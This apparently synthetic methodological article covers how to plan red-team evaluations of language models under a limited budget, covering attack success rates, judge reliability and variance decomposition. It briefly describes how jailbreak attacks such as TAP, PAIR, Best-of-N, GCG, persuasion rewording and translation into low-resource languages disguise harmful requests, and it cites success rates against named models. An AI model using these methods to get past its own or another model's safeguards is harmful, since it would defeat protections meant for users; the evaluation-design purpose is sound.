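# Choosing which red-team tests to run when the full grid is too large

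## The test grid and the budget

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it from military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy against its own side's plans, to computer security. With large language models, the weakness is usually a response that the developer has trained the model to withhold, such as instructions for a crime or targeted harassment. AI companies now red-team their models before release, and the European Union's AI Act has made the practice part of regulation.

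One such test uses little of an evaluator's fixed budget, but there are a great many combinations of attack, model and language, and the result for one is often a poor guide to another. The evaluator can run only a small share of them, and the choice of which to run limits what the results can show. Statisticians have studied such choices for about a century under the name of experimental design, mostly for agriculture and industry.

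### From request to verdict

A test begins with a harmful request, a plain sentence asking for something the model ought to refuse. Evaluators often draw their requests from published collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and most collections of this kind are in English, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out. An attack then rewrites the request or wraps it in other text, the target model (the model under test) generates a response, and a judge decides whether the response does what the request asked. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, set this out in three steps:

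attack prompt = T(request); response = M(attack prompt); verdict = Judge(response, request)

Here T is the attack and M is the target. The judge compares the response with the original request because the attack may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

Some attacks are fixed templates that fit any request. Others translate the request, encode it, or approach the subject over several turns of conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated loop in which a second language model writes the attack, an evaluator scores the target's response, and the attacker model repeatedly revises its text based on the score. A loop may need dozens of responses from the target where a template needs one, so it can use more of the budget.

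The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and the choice can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Out of 150 pairs of request and model, a keyword check counted 144 successes (96.0%), because it accepts any response that lacks a stock refusal. A language model with a stricter scoring guide counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The paper had no independent labels, so its figures show that the judges disagreed but don't measure either judge's error rate. Still, the translated responses leave little doubt that the keyword check overcounted. Every cell in a grid needs to use the same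 judge, or differences between judges will look like differences between models.

### Factors, cells and repeats

The remaining terms come from experimental design, and an invented example will help explain them. An evaluator wants to try 30 attacks on 6 models in 12 languages. She has 100 harmful requests, wants five responses to each, and has a total budget of 20,000 responses.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
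|---|---|---|
| Factor | Something the evaluator varies | Language |
| Level | One value that a factor takes | Arabic, one of 12 levels |
| Cell | One combination of attack, model and language | Attack 7 on model 3 in Arabic |
| Seed | The random draw behind one response; a new seed repeats the same test | The fifth response to an identical prompt |
| Target call | One response generated by the model under test | A complete cell takes 100 × 5 = 500 |
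| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of attempts that the judge counts as successes | 20 successes in 500 attempts: 4% |
| ASR@k | The share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds | The same 20 successes, on 20 different requests: ASR@5 = 20% |
| Interaction | The effect of one factor depends on the level of another | An attack works in English but not in Arabic |
| Full factorial | A test that runs every cell | Every attack on every model in every language |

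The two success rates are easy to confuse because papers call both of them ASR. Xu and colleagues divide successes by attempts, while Nguyen and colleagues divide by requests and count a request as a success if any response to it passes, which makes their rate ASR@k. As the table shows, the same 20 successes can give a rate of 4% or 20%.

Requests and seeds both serve as repeats inside a cell. A new request tests whether the attack carries over to other subject matter, while a new seed only shows how much the model's behaviour varies by chance, which can be a lot. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack. The stricter judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put that share at 42%.

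Some studies do test every combination, but on grids of modest size. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, gave four models 363 prompts in two languages and two formats (text alone, and text with an image), for a total of 363 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 5,808 responses. *AMT-X* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, tested six models on seven harmful goals and ran the 42 combinations three times to see how much the results varied by chance. Ford and colleagues limited the total by taking one response per prompt in each condition, and *AMT-X* did so by using seven goals, where the example has 100 requests.

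### Why one cell is a poor guide to another

Evaluators need a grid because the factors interact. If the factors acted separately, evaluators could try every attack on one model and one attack on every model, then fill in the rest by addition.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with *OpenRT*, a software framework that includes 37 attacks. An attack called Mousetrap, which buries the request in nested logic, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-5.2 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5. Another attack, MML, which hides the request across text and an image, succeeded on 4.5% against GPT-5.2 and 75.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose an evaluator had run every combination except MML on Claude Haiku 4.5, and estimated that one by adding the effects of attack and model. MML's success rate on GPT-5.2 is 93 points lower than Mousetrap's, so subtracting 93 points from Mousetrap's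 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a forecast of −93%, against a measured 75%. This is an extreme case. In the same study, the attack EvoSynth exceeded 70% on all 20 models, and addition would have done little harm there, but an evaluator does not know in advance which kind of attack she has.

The effect of language also depends on the model. Ford and colleagues found that, averaged over two formats, Pixtral Large was more vulnerable than Qwen Omni in English (about 50% against 31%) but less vulnerable in Mexican Spanish (32% against 36%). Different people rated the two languages. A more lenient Spanish panel could have lowered every model's rate, but it is unlikely to explain why Pixtral Large's rate fell while Qwen Omni's rose.

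Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, held the attack fixed and varied the model and the output language. The attack disguises a harmful request as a data-completion task. On requests about financial crime, its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic, but against the smaller Flash-Lite it stayed high, at 97% and 100%. Each cell had only 30 requests and one seed, so the 33% has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 51%, which is wide but still far below 100%. Flash also often ignored the language instruction on these requests and answered in English, so the results labelled "Arabic" include English answers.

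The effect of language varies between test settings, so results from one setting do not show which factors matter in another. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that a single model's unsafe rate can differ by more than 50% between languages. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Sonnet, a Claude model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents over several turns and found that languages other than English did not consistently help the attacker.

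### What the full grid costs

In the running example, 30 attacks × 6 models × 12 languages make 2,160 cells. At 500 calls per cell, the full grid takes 1,080,000 target calls, and the budget of 20,000 covers 1.9% of it. The evaluator could spread the budget evenly, which allows about nine calls per cell, or nine of the 100 requests with one seed each. The evaluator could instead complete 40 cells and leave 2,120 untested. Forty cells would cover six attacks on all six models in one language, with four cells left over.

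Adding one language to the grid takes 30 × 6 × 500 = 90,000 more calls, four and a half times the whole budget, and adding one model takes 180,000. Even the smallest addition, a single harmful request, takes 10,800 because it has to run in every cell with every seed.

Adding a factor is worse, because it multiplies the total. Testing each model with and without a protective system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) would double the grid to 2,160,000 calls. Five such yes-or-no settings would multiply the original grid by 2⁵ = 32, to about 34.6 million calls. Combining attacks also multiplies the number of tests. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports over 8 trillion two-tactic combinations from a pool of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics.

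### Target calls, other calls and money

The example measures its budget in target calls, as defined in *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Each independently generated response counts as one call, even if a single request to the provider's interface returns several. *Fair ASR* gives three reasons for using this unit. Every attack that works from outside the model has to query the target, anyone can count the queries, and providers limit access through quotas and abuse detection. The main alternative is to count arithmetic operations, which can only be estimated for a closed model. Counting calls also guards against comparing attacks at unequal budgets, which can reverse their ranking.

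The example also assumes that one attempt takes one call. If an iterative attack queries the target up to 20 times per attempt, a complete cell could take 10,000 calls instead of 500, which would use half the budget on one of the 2,160 cells.

The number of target calls does not predict an attack's other costs. With a ceiling of 100 target calls per request, He and colleagues found that an attack called ReNeLLM needed only 3.9 on average, but it made heavy use of an attacker model to rewrite its prompts. PAIR, which also uses an attacker model, needed 47.8 target calls but far fewer attacker calls. Token use does not track the number of calls either, and providers usually charge by the token, or word fragment. In tests by Wang and colleagues on GPT-5.2, the multi-turn attack Crescendo used more tokens than the genetic search AutoDAN (6.11 million against 5.14 million) with about an eighth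 as many calls. Xu and colleagues measured a 500-fold range in token use on one small model, from about 889 tokens for a template attack to 444,005 for one that optimises its prompt step by step.

The responses then have to be judged. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), the judge model processed roughly 1,800 to 2,200 input tokens per response, while the target generated 180 to 320. The paper's query budget still excludes judge calls, as such budgets commonly do. Human judging is even slower. Ford and colleagues had nine people rate each response, so 5,808 responses required 52,272 ratings. At that rate, the 20,000 responses in the running example would require 180,000. An evaluator can therefore run out of judging capacity, attacker-model calls or money before she uses all her target calls. She needs a separate limit for each, and the tightest limit determines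 the design.

### Three ways to economise

Since the full grid is too large to run, the evaluator can run fewer cells, run fewer repeats in each cell, or predict the results for the cells she leaves out.

Testing fewer cells keeps the estimates for those cells precise but provides no direct evidence about the others. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed adversary and the sampling. An untested cell may therefore have a different rate from the tested ones, and a failure that occurs only there will go unnoticed however many calls the evaluator makes elsewhere.

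Running fewer repeats keeps every cell in the test but makes each estimate coarse. With nine calls per cell, a measured rate can move only in steps of about 11 percentage points. If an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that all nine fail and the cell looks safe. A model's average is much more precise, because nine calls in each of its 360 cells add up to 3,240 calls. Spreading calls evenly may therefore be good enough for ranking six models but nearly useless for certifying that a single cell is safe.

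Prediction can fill in many cells without any target calls, but it relies on assumptions. The evaluator has to assume, for example, that related attacks behave alike, or that a language shifts every model's rate by a similar amount. When an assumption fails, the forecasts are wrong, usually less obviously than the −93% above. She can also combine the three approaches. Running a third of the cells (720) with 27 calls each takes 19,440 calls and leaves 1,440 cells to predict. The remaining 560 calls are enough to check about 20 of those predictions.

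## Deciding what the test must establish

The evaluator in the running example has 20,000 calls to divide among cells, repeats and checks on predictions, and how she should divide them depends on what she wants to learn. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists defining the objective as a step that comes before running any tests.

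Statisticians call the exact quantity a test should estimate its estimand. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) takes the idea from guidelines for clinical trials and divides an estimand into four parts: the population it covers, how the evaluator gathers and handles data, what she measures on each item, and how she combines the measurements into one number. "The attack success rate of model 3" specifies none of these. A complete version would be "the share of these 100 requests for which attack 7, in Arabic, gets a response from model 3 that our judge scores as harmful, within five attempts".

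### Five purposes

| Purpose | Estimand | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | Whether at least one combination produces a confirmed harmful response | Missing a failure that exists |
| Estimate an average rate | The weighted mean success rate over a stated set of cells | Reporting a biased figure, because of unrepresentative cells or a poor judge |
| Compare models or attacks | The difference between two rates under the same conditions | Ranking the worse one first |
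| Learn which factors matter | The change in the rate when one factor changes, and how far that change depends on the other factors | Dropping a factor that matters, or crediting it with another factor's effect |
| Bound a failure rate from above | The true failure rate over a stated set of cells, for which the test gives an upper limit | Declaring a high rate low |

An evaluator who only wants to find a failure can test wherever she suspects trouble. One confirmed failure is enough, and a false alarm does little harm because she can read the response and run the prompt again. But she cannot then report the share of her attacks that succeeded as the model's average failure rate. If she drops attacks that fail and repeats attacks that work, that share depends on her search as well as on the model. To estimate an average, she has to choose cells by a rule that gives each one a known chance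 of selection.

Comparing two models takes far more calls than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates the number of calls for both at a failure rate of 1%. A model that fails this often has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent attempts without a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model fails half as often (80% power), Kaur needs about 3,679 attempts on each model. For the six models in the example, the bound would take 1,794 calls and the comparison 22,074, which is more than the whole budget.

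A method can also be accurate on average and still rank models wrongly. Binette and Reiter compared two models that predict house prices, with typical errors of about $200,000 and $74,000. They scored each model by cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. The scores were nearly unbiased for both models, yet the worse model scored better in 75% of repetitions.

To learn which factors matter, an evaluator must vary them separately. If she tests model 1 only in English and model 2 only in Arabic, she cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the language. Statisticians call this aliasing. It can ruin a study of what causes failures, but it does no harm if she only wants to find any failure.

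The consequences of each mistake should also set the statistical standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studying whether AI helps people do harm, argues that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and lenient corrections when a study runs many tests. When a study finds no significant difference, it recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance.

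Lenient corrections for multiple testing suit a search better than a published ranking. If the evaluator tested all 2,160 cells at the usual 5% threshold and no cell was unusual, she would still expect about 108 false alarms. She can recheck these during a search, but readers of a published ranking would mistake them for findings.

Kaur calculates how many attempts a test needs from the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the test must then cut those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, that takes 915 attempts without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

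### Averages, worst cases and weights

An average failure rate helps estimate how much harm a model will do overall if the cells are weighted by how often they come up in use. But attackers can try several cells and keep the one that works, so the worst cell may matter more to them than the average. Suppose model A fails on 1% of attempts in all 360 of its cells, while model B fails on 60% in three cells and on 0.1% in the other 357. Model B has the lower average, at 0.6%, but it is much easier to break for anyone who finds those three cells.

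The evaluator can measure the worst case in more than one way. She can report the success rate of the most successful attack, which describes an attacker who uses only that attack. Or she can count a request as broken if any of the 30 attacks breaks it, which describes an attacker who tries them all. The second rate is at least as high as the first.

The highest measured rate also tends to overstate the highest true rate, because luck affects which cell scores highest. If all 360 cells of a model had a true rate of 10% and each received nine calls, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one cell had four or more successes, a measured rate of at least 44%. To claim a worst case, the evaluator needs to retest the highest-scoring cell with fresh calls.

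Every average has weights, even if nobody chose them. Equal weights over 12 languages give English about 8% of the total, whatever share of users write in English. He et al. re-tested 11 attacks and averaged the results over five models with equal weights. Best-of-N, which resubmits a request with random changes to its characters until one version works, averaged 81.3%. TAP, in which an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, averaged 70.3%. But on GPT-4o alone, TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5%. TAP would have had the higher average if GPT-4o had carried more than about 41% of the weight and the other four models had shared the rest equally.

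Choosing which cases to include also determines how much each one counts toward the average. Nguyen and colleagues report an average success rate of 68.3% over eight attacks, measured by keyword matching. Including plain requests, sent with no attack, lowers the average to 62.1%.

### A fixed list or a sample

The 30 attacks in the example may be the only ones the evaluator cares about, or they may stand for attacks in general. If she cares only about these 30, her uncertainty comes only from the calls she did not make, and a full grid with enough seeds would remove nearly all of it. If they are a sample from a wider population, she would still be uncertain after running the full grid, because a different 30 attacks would have given a different average.

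He and colleagues' results suggest how large this uncertainty is. The average success rates of their 11 attacks range from 24.1% to 98.7%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. If the 30 attacks in the example were a random sample from a population that varied as much, their mean would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points (1.96 × 25/√30) even after 1,080,000 calls. Reducing that margin would require testing more attacks rather than adding seeds.

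Attacks are almost never a random sample. Evaluators use the ones with public code, and nobody has a complete list of current attacks to draw from, let alone future ones. A claim about attacks in general therefore depends mostly on an argument that the chosen ones are typical. Requests are easier to sample, since an evaluator can draw 100 at random from a collection of several thousand and generalise the results to that collection.

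One test can treat some factors as fixed and others as samples. For example, He and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the requests 2,000 times while holding the attacks and models fixed. These margins show how much the results might change with other requests of the same kind, but they leave out variation from rerunning the attacks and from disagreement between judges. For ordinary benchmarks, NIST calls performance on the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3.

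Testers often care most about the prompts a model will receive in use, which may differ from test prompts. Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most real queries are harmless, so this gap does not show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. But without some assumption linking test prompts to those received in use, finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

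### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful when both the two quantities being estimated make sense to compare ("conceptual coherence") and the measured rates accurately reflect those quantities ("measurement validity"). They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since it involves no claim about rates.

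One published comparison tested two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which changes the model's sampling settings and leaves the prompt alone, scored 89%. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The first figure measures success when the response is picked from 392 attempts and the second measures success in a single attempt, so testing more requests would not have made them comparable.

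Giving both attacks the same number of target calls removes this mismatch, but the evaluator still has to decide how many. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% with 5 calls per request but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% with 100. The test used 200 requests, so TAP's lead at 5 calls is clear, but the 4.5-point gap at 100 calls comes from nine requests and could be chance. The averages over five models make the reversal more convincing. On a second set of requests, TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

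The right budget depends on how the model is deployed. Five calls might suit a provider that suspends suspicious accounts quickly, and 100 might suit a model that attackers can run on their own computers. An evaluator with no strong reason to choose one budget should report the rate at several.

The way attempts are arranged can also change which attack scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request in layers of fiction with one that rewrites it repeatedly. Rewriting scored 64% and fiction 32% when the fiction attack got one response and rewriting got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the fiction attack got five responses and rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds, rewriting scored 16% and fiction 66%. The second setup gave rewriting both fewer attempts and fewer starting points, so we can't tell from this experiment which reduction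 hurt it more.

Measurement validity depends largely on the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model's responses, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second model's, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Using the same judge throughout is necessary but not sufficient, so the evaluator also needs to check the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

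The scoring method can change how attacks rank. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under a model judge, at 2.7%. An evaluator choosing which attacks to keep for a larger test would have made opposite decisions about it depending on the method.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges score the same set of responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3. With GCG as the attack, the success rate was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 according to a HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. A human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.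 One person supplied all the human labels, so they are only a reference point.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness, while only five developed their own. Without a definition, nobody can say which judge is wrong. The requests themselves can also be poorly chosen. One large study reported success rates above 80% in the category of requests violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests the study had listed in that category and judged that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of them.

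### A real grid with gaps

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attempt as a success if at least four of five judge models agreed. Besides TAP, the study used PAP, which rewords a request once with a persuasion technique; PAIR, which revises a prompt repeatedly; and H4RM3L, a set of fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play. A software fault cut short the PAIR run on Fable 5, and Franco abandoned the PAIR run on Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

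| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% (38 of 55 subcategories) | 4.70% (27 of 55 subcategories) | Not run |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only TAP and PAP ran at full scale on all three models, so only they support a three-way comparison. On these two families, the attack success rates are 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The total numbers of successful attacks, 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, are misleading because Fable 5.1 faced less than a quarter as many attempts. The success rates over all attempts are 2.0% and 8.2%, but most of that fourfold gap arises because 46,956 of the attempts on Opus 4.8 used H4RM3L, which almost never works.

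Even this comparison depends on which quantity is estimated. The combined figure weights TAP and PAP equally, and nearly all of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 comes from PAP. If two of five judges are enough for a success, Opus 4.8 becomes slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest combined rate at every threshold, but it gave no response to 44% of the attempts. Among TAP attempts that did get a response, its rate is 9.7%, close to Opus 4.8's 10.1%. The rate per attempt is the better guide to what an attacker will obtain, while the rate per response shows how well the model resists attacks when it responds.

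The comparison would change again if the test had to establish worst-case rates. Fable 5.1's rate reaches 45.6% on requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 has the best average of the three but the worst rate on misinformation, at 21.7%.

The grid also contains an alias, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model. Part of Fable 5.1's higher rate may therefore come from a stronger attacker. The attacker is unlikely to explain all of it, because Fable 5.1's rate on child-safety requests under TAP was almost half that of Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle this. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were tested with the same attacker, so comparing them does not have this problem.

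### What to write down before the first run

An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the budget, judge or weights that favour a conclusion, perhaps without noticing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers record the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule in advance, and Kaur recommends the same practice for safety evaluations. For a red-team grid, the record should cover the following:

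- The main purpose of the test and the decision that depends on it. Any secondary purpose needs its own share of the calls.
- The models, attacks, languages and requests that the claim covers, which of these are fixed lists and which are samples, and the weights. If the target is a worst case, the record should define it.
- What counts as harm, with the judge's version, prompt and cutoff, and the treatment of empty responses and disagreements between judges.
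- The number of attempts per request, the stopping rule, the attacker model and the target's sampling settings. In a comparison, these should be the same on both sides.
- The smallest difference, or the highest failure rate, that would change the decision, and the acceptable chance of each kind of mistake.
- The rule for choosing cells and the order of running them. If each attack runs on all six models before the next one starts, an early end to the money leaves a smaller grid that still supports a comparison.
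- The pilot history, including the prompts and models that the evaluator tried and any early results that influenced the plan.

She can still report analyses that she thinks of later, provided that she labels them as exploratory.

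## Running a pilot to find what moves the results

Before the main test, an evaluator can run a small pilot to find out how much requests, seeds and judges each affect the score. She needs to know this to decide sensibly how many of each to use. If two judges disagree on a third of the responses, for example, extra seeds will not make the result much more trustworthy. The pilot may take only a few per cent of the budget.

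### Splitting the variance of a score

The pilot needs to be crossed, meaning every level of one factor appears with every level of the others. Suppose a tester collects two responses to each of several harmful requests, using a different seed for each response, and has three judges score every response under two wordings of the judging instructions. If one judge scores nearly everything higher than the other two, the variance comes from the judges. If the judges have similar averages but disagree about which requests succeeded, it comes from an interaction between request and judge. If all the judges pass one response to a request and fail the other, the difference comes from the seed.

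Statisticians estimate these variances together with a mixed model, a regression that treats some factors (requests, for instance) as random draws from a larger population, and that can also help predict cells nobody ran. The approach comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers use it to decide how many raters and questions an exam needs. Once the evaluator has the variances, she can project the error of a design she has not run. For the average score in one cell, a simplified version is:

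variance of the average = request/N + seed/(N × S) + wording/W + judge/J + request-by-judge/(N × J) + wording-by-judge/(W × J) + remainder/(N × S × W × J)

Each name stands for the variance from that source. N is the number of requests, S the seeds per request, W the wordings and J the judges. The remainder covers the other interactions and the judges' own randomness. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Adding requests or seeds doesn't change the judge/J term, because neither N nor S appears in it.

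Suppose a pilot gives these variances, in squared percentage points: request 500, seed 300, wording 1, judge 36, request-by-judge 200, wording-by-judge 12 and remainder 200. With 100 requests and one of everything else, the variance of the mean result is 5 + 3 + 1 + 36 + 2 + 12 + 2 = 61, so the standard error is √61, or 7.8 percentage points. The table compares this design with three others.

| Design for one cell | Target calls | Judge calls | Standard error, for any suitable judge | Standard error, for these judges and wordings only |
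|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 seed, 1 wording, 1 judge | 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 requests, 5 seeds, 1 wording, 1 judge | 500 | 500 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 500 requests, 1 seed, 1 wording, 1 judge | 500 | 500 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 requests, 1 seed, 3 wordings, 3 judges | 100 | 900 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If she wants a rate that applies across all suitable judges, adding two judges and two wordings helps far more than adding 400 target calls. If she only claims a rate "according to this judge, with these instructions", the wording, judge and wording-by-judge terms drop out, and adding requests becomes the better choice. New requests also help more than new seeds in both columns, because they average out the request variance as well as the seed variance.

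### Judges as a source of error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also paid his salary for the work. He put 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts to four models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After he dropped three refusals, 141 prompt-response pairs remained. Three judge models scored each pair repeatedly under several wordings. About 94% of the pairs were clearly safe, and most of the variance came from the other 6%, where the judges disagreed.

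| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Each remaining source | Under 5% |

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge explains it. Noise between repeated calls was large for a single item, but averaging over many calls reduced its contribution to the error of the average to less than 0.5%.

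Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. The usual design has one judge, one wording and no repeats. Using three wordings and three judges cut its standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. The full factorial, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, reduced it by only an extra 5% at 120 times the cost of the usual design. Trading some items for more judges lowered the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

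These shares are from AILuminate and may be quite different on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, and the prompt terms together explained 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt wording. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut short. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt terms would have explained 70%. The wordings in a pilot therefore have to include the same instructions, or the pilot will measure the effect of a mistake in one of them.

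Ignoring these sources makes confidence intervals less reliable as the test grows. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around the result for one judge and wording.

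The effect of wording can be much larger than it was on AILuminate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests using 12 wordings of the judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Even among wordings with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points. DeepSeek ranked least safe under every wording, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

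The two studies are compatible. Messing's wording term covers only a shift that all the judges share, and a wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient counts as a wording-by-judge effect. Zhang's main experiment had one judge, so its swings contain both effects. The studies also used different requests. Copyright requests made up a quarter of Zhang's set, and their harmful rate swung by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. An evaluator with no copyright requests would probably see a much smaller effect of wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the study does not show which wording is right.

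### Judges who agree and are wrong

A decomposition of variance measures how much judges disagree. It cannot detect an error that they all make, and adding judges does not remove that error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, the judges did little better than chance. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

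The judges' near-chance accuracy applies to hard cases rather than ordinary use. The study labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses as harmful. These hard cases still largely determine an attack success rate, because an attempt counts as a success only if a judge flags it.

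The errors also varied with the combination of attack and model. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Best-of-N was affected most because it samples many responses and keeps any that the judge flags, including false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

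In multi-turn tests, the model that plays the attacker, or "auditor", is another source of variance. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) crossed target models, auditors and judges on eight Norwegian safety scenarios. Partial η² was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. This measure divides the variance from one factor by that variance plus the unexplained variance, so the figures need not add up to 1. The targets included versions with their refusals deliberately removed, which should widen the differences between targets, but analysing the modified and unmodified targets separately gave similar results.

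Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect cancels when an evaluator compares two targets, because a harsh judge lowers both scores. The auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way, since a stronger auditor may expose one target more than the other. This supports the suspicion that a newer attacker model raised Fable 5.1's rate in Franco's study. The judge's effect cancels only to the extent that it is the same for both targets, and the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that under attack it often isn't. Messing's model has no term for an interaction between target and judge, so an evaluator who compares models has to add one.

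### How strongly attack, model and language interact

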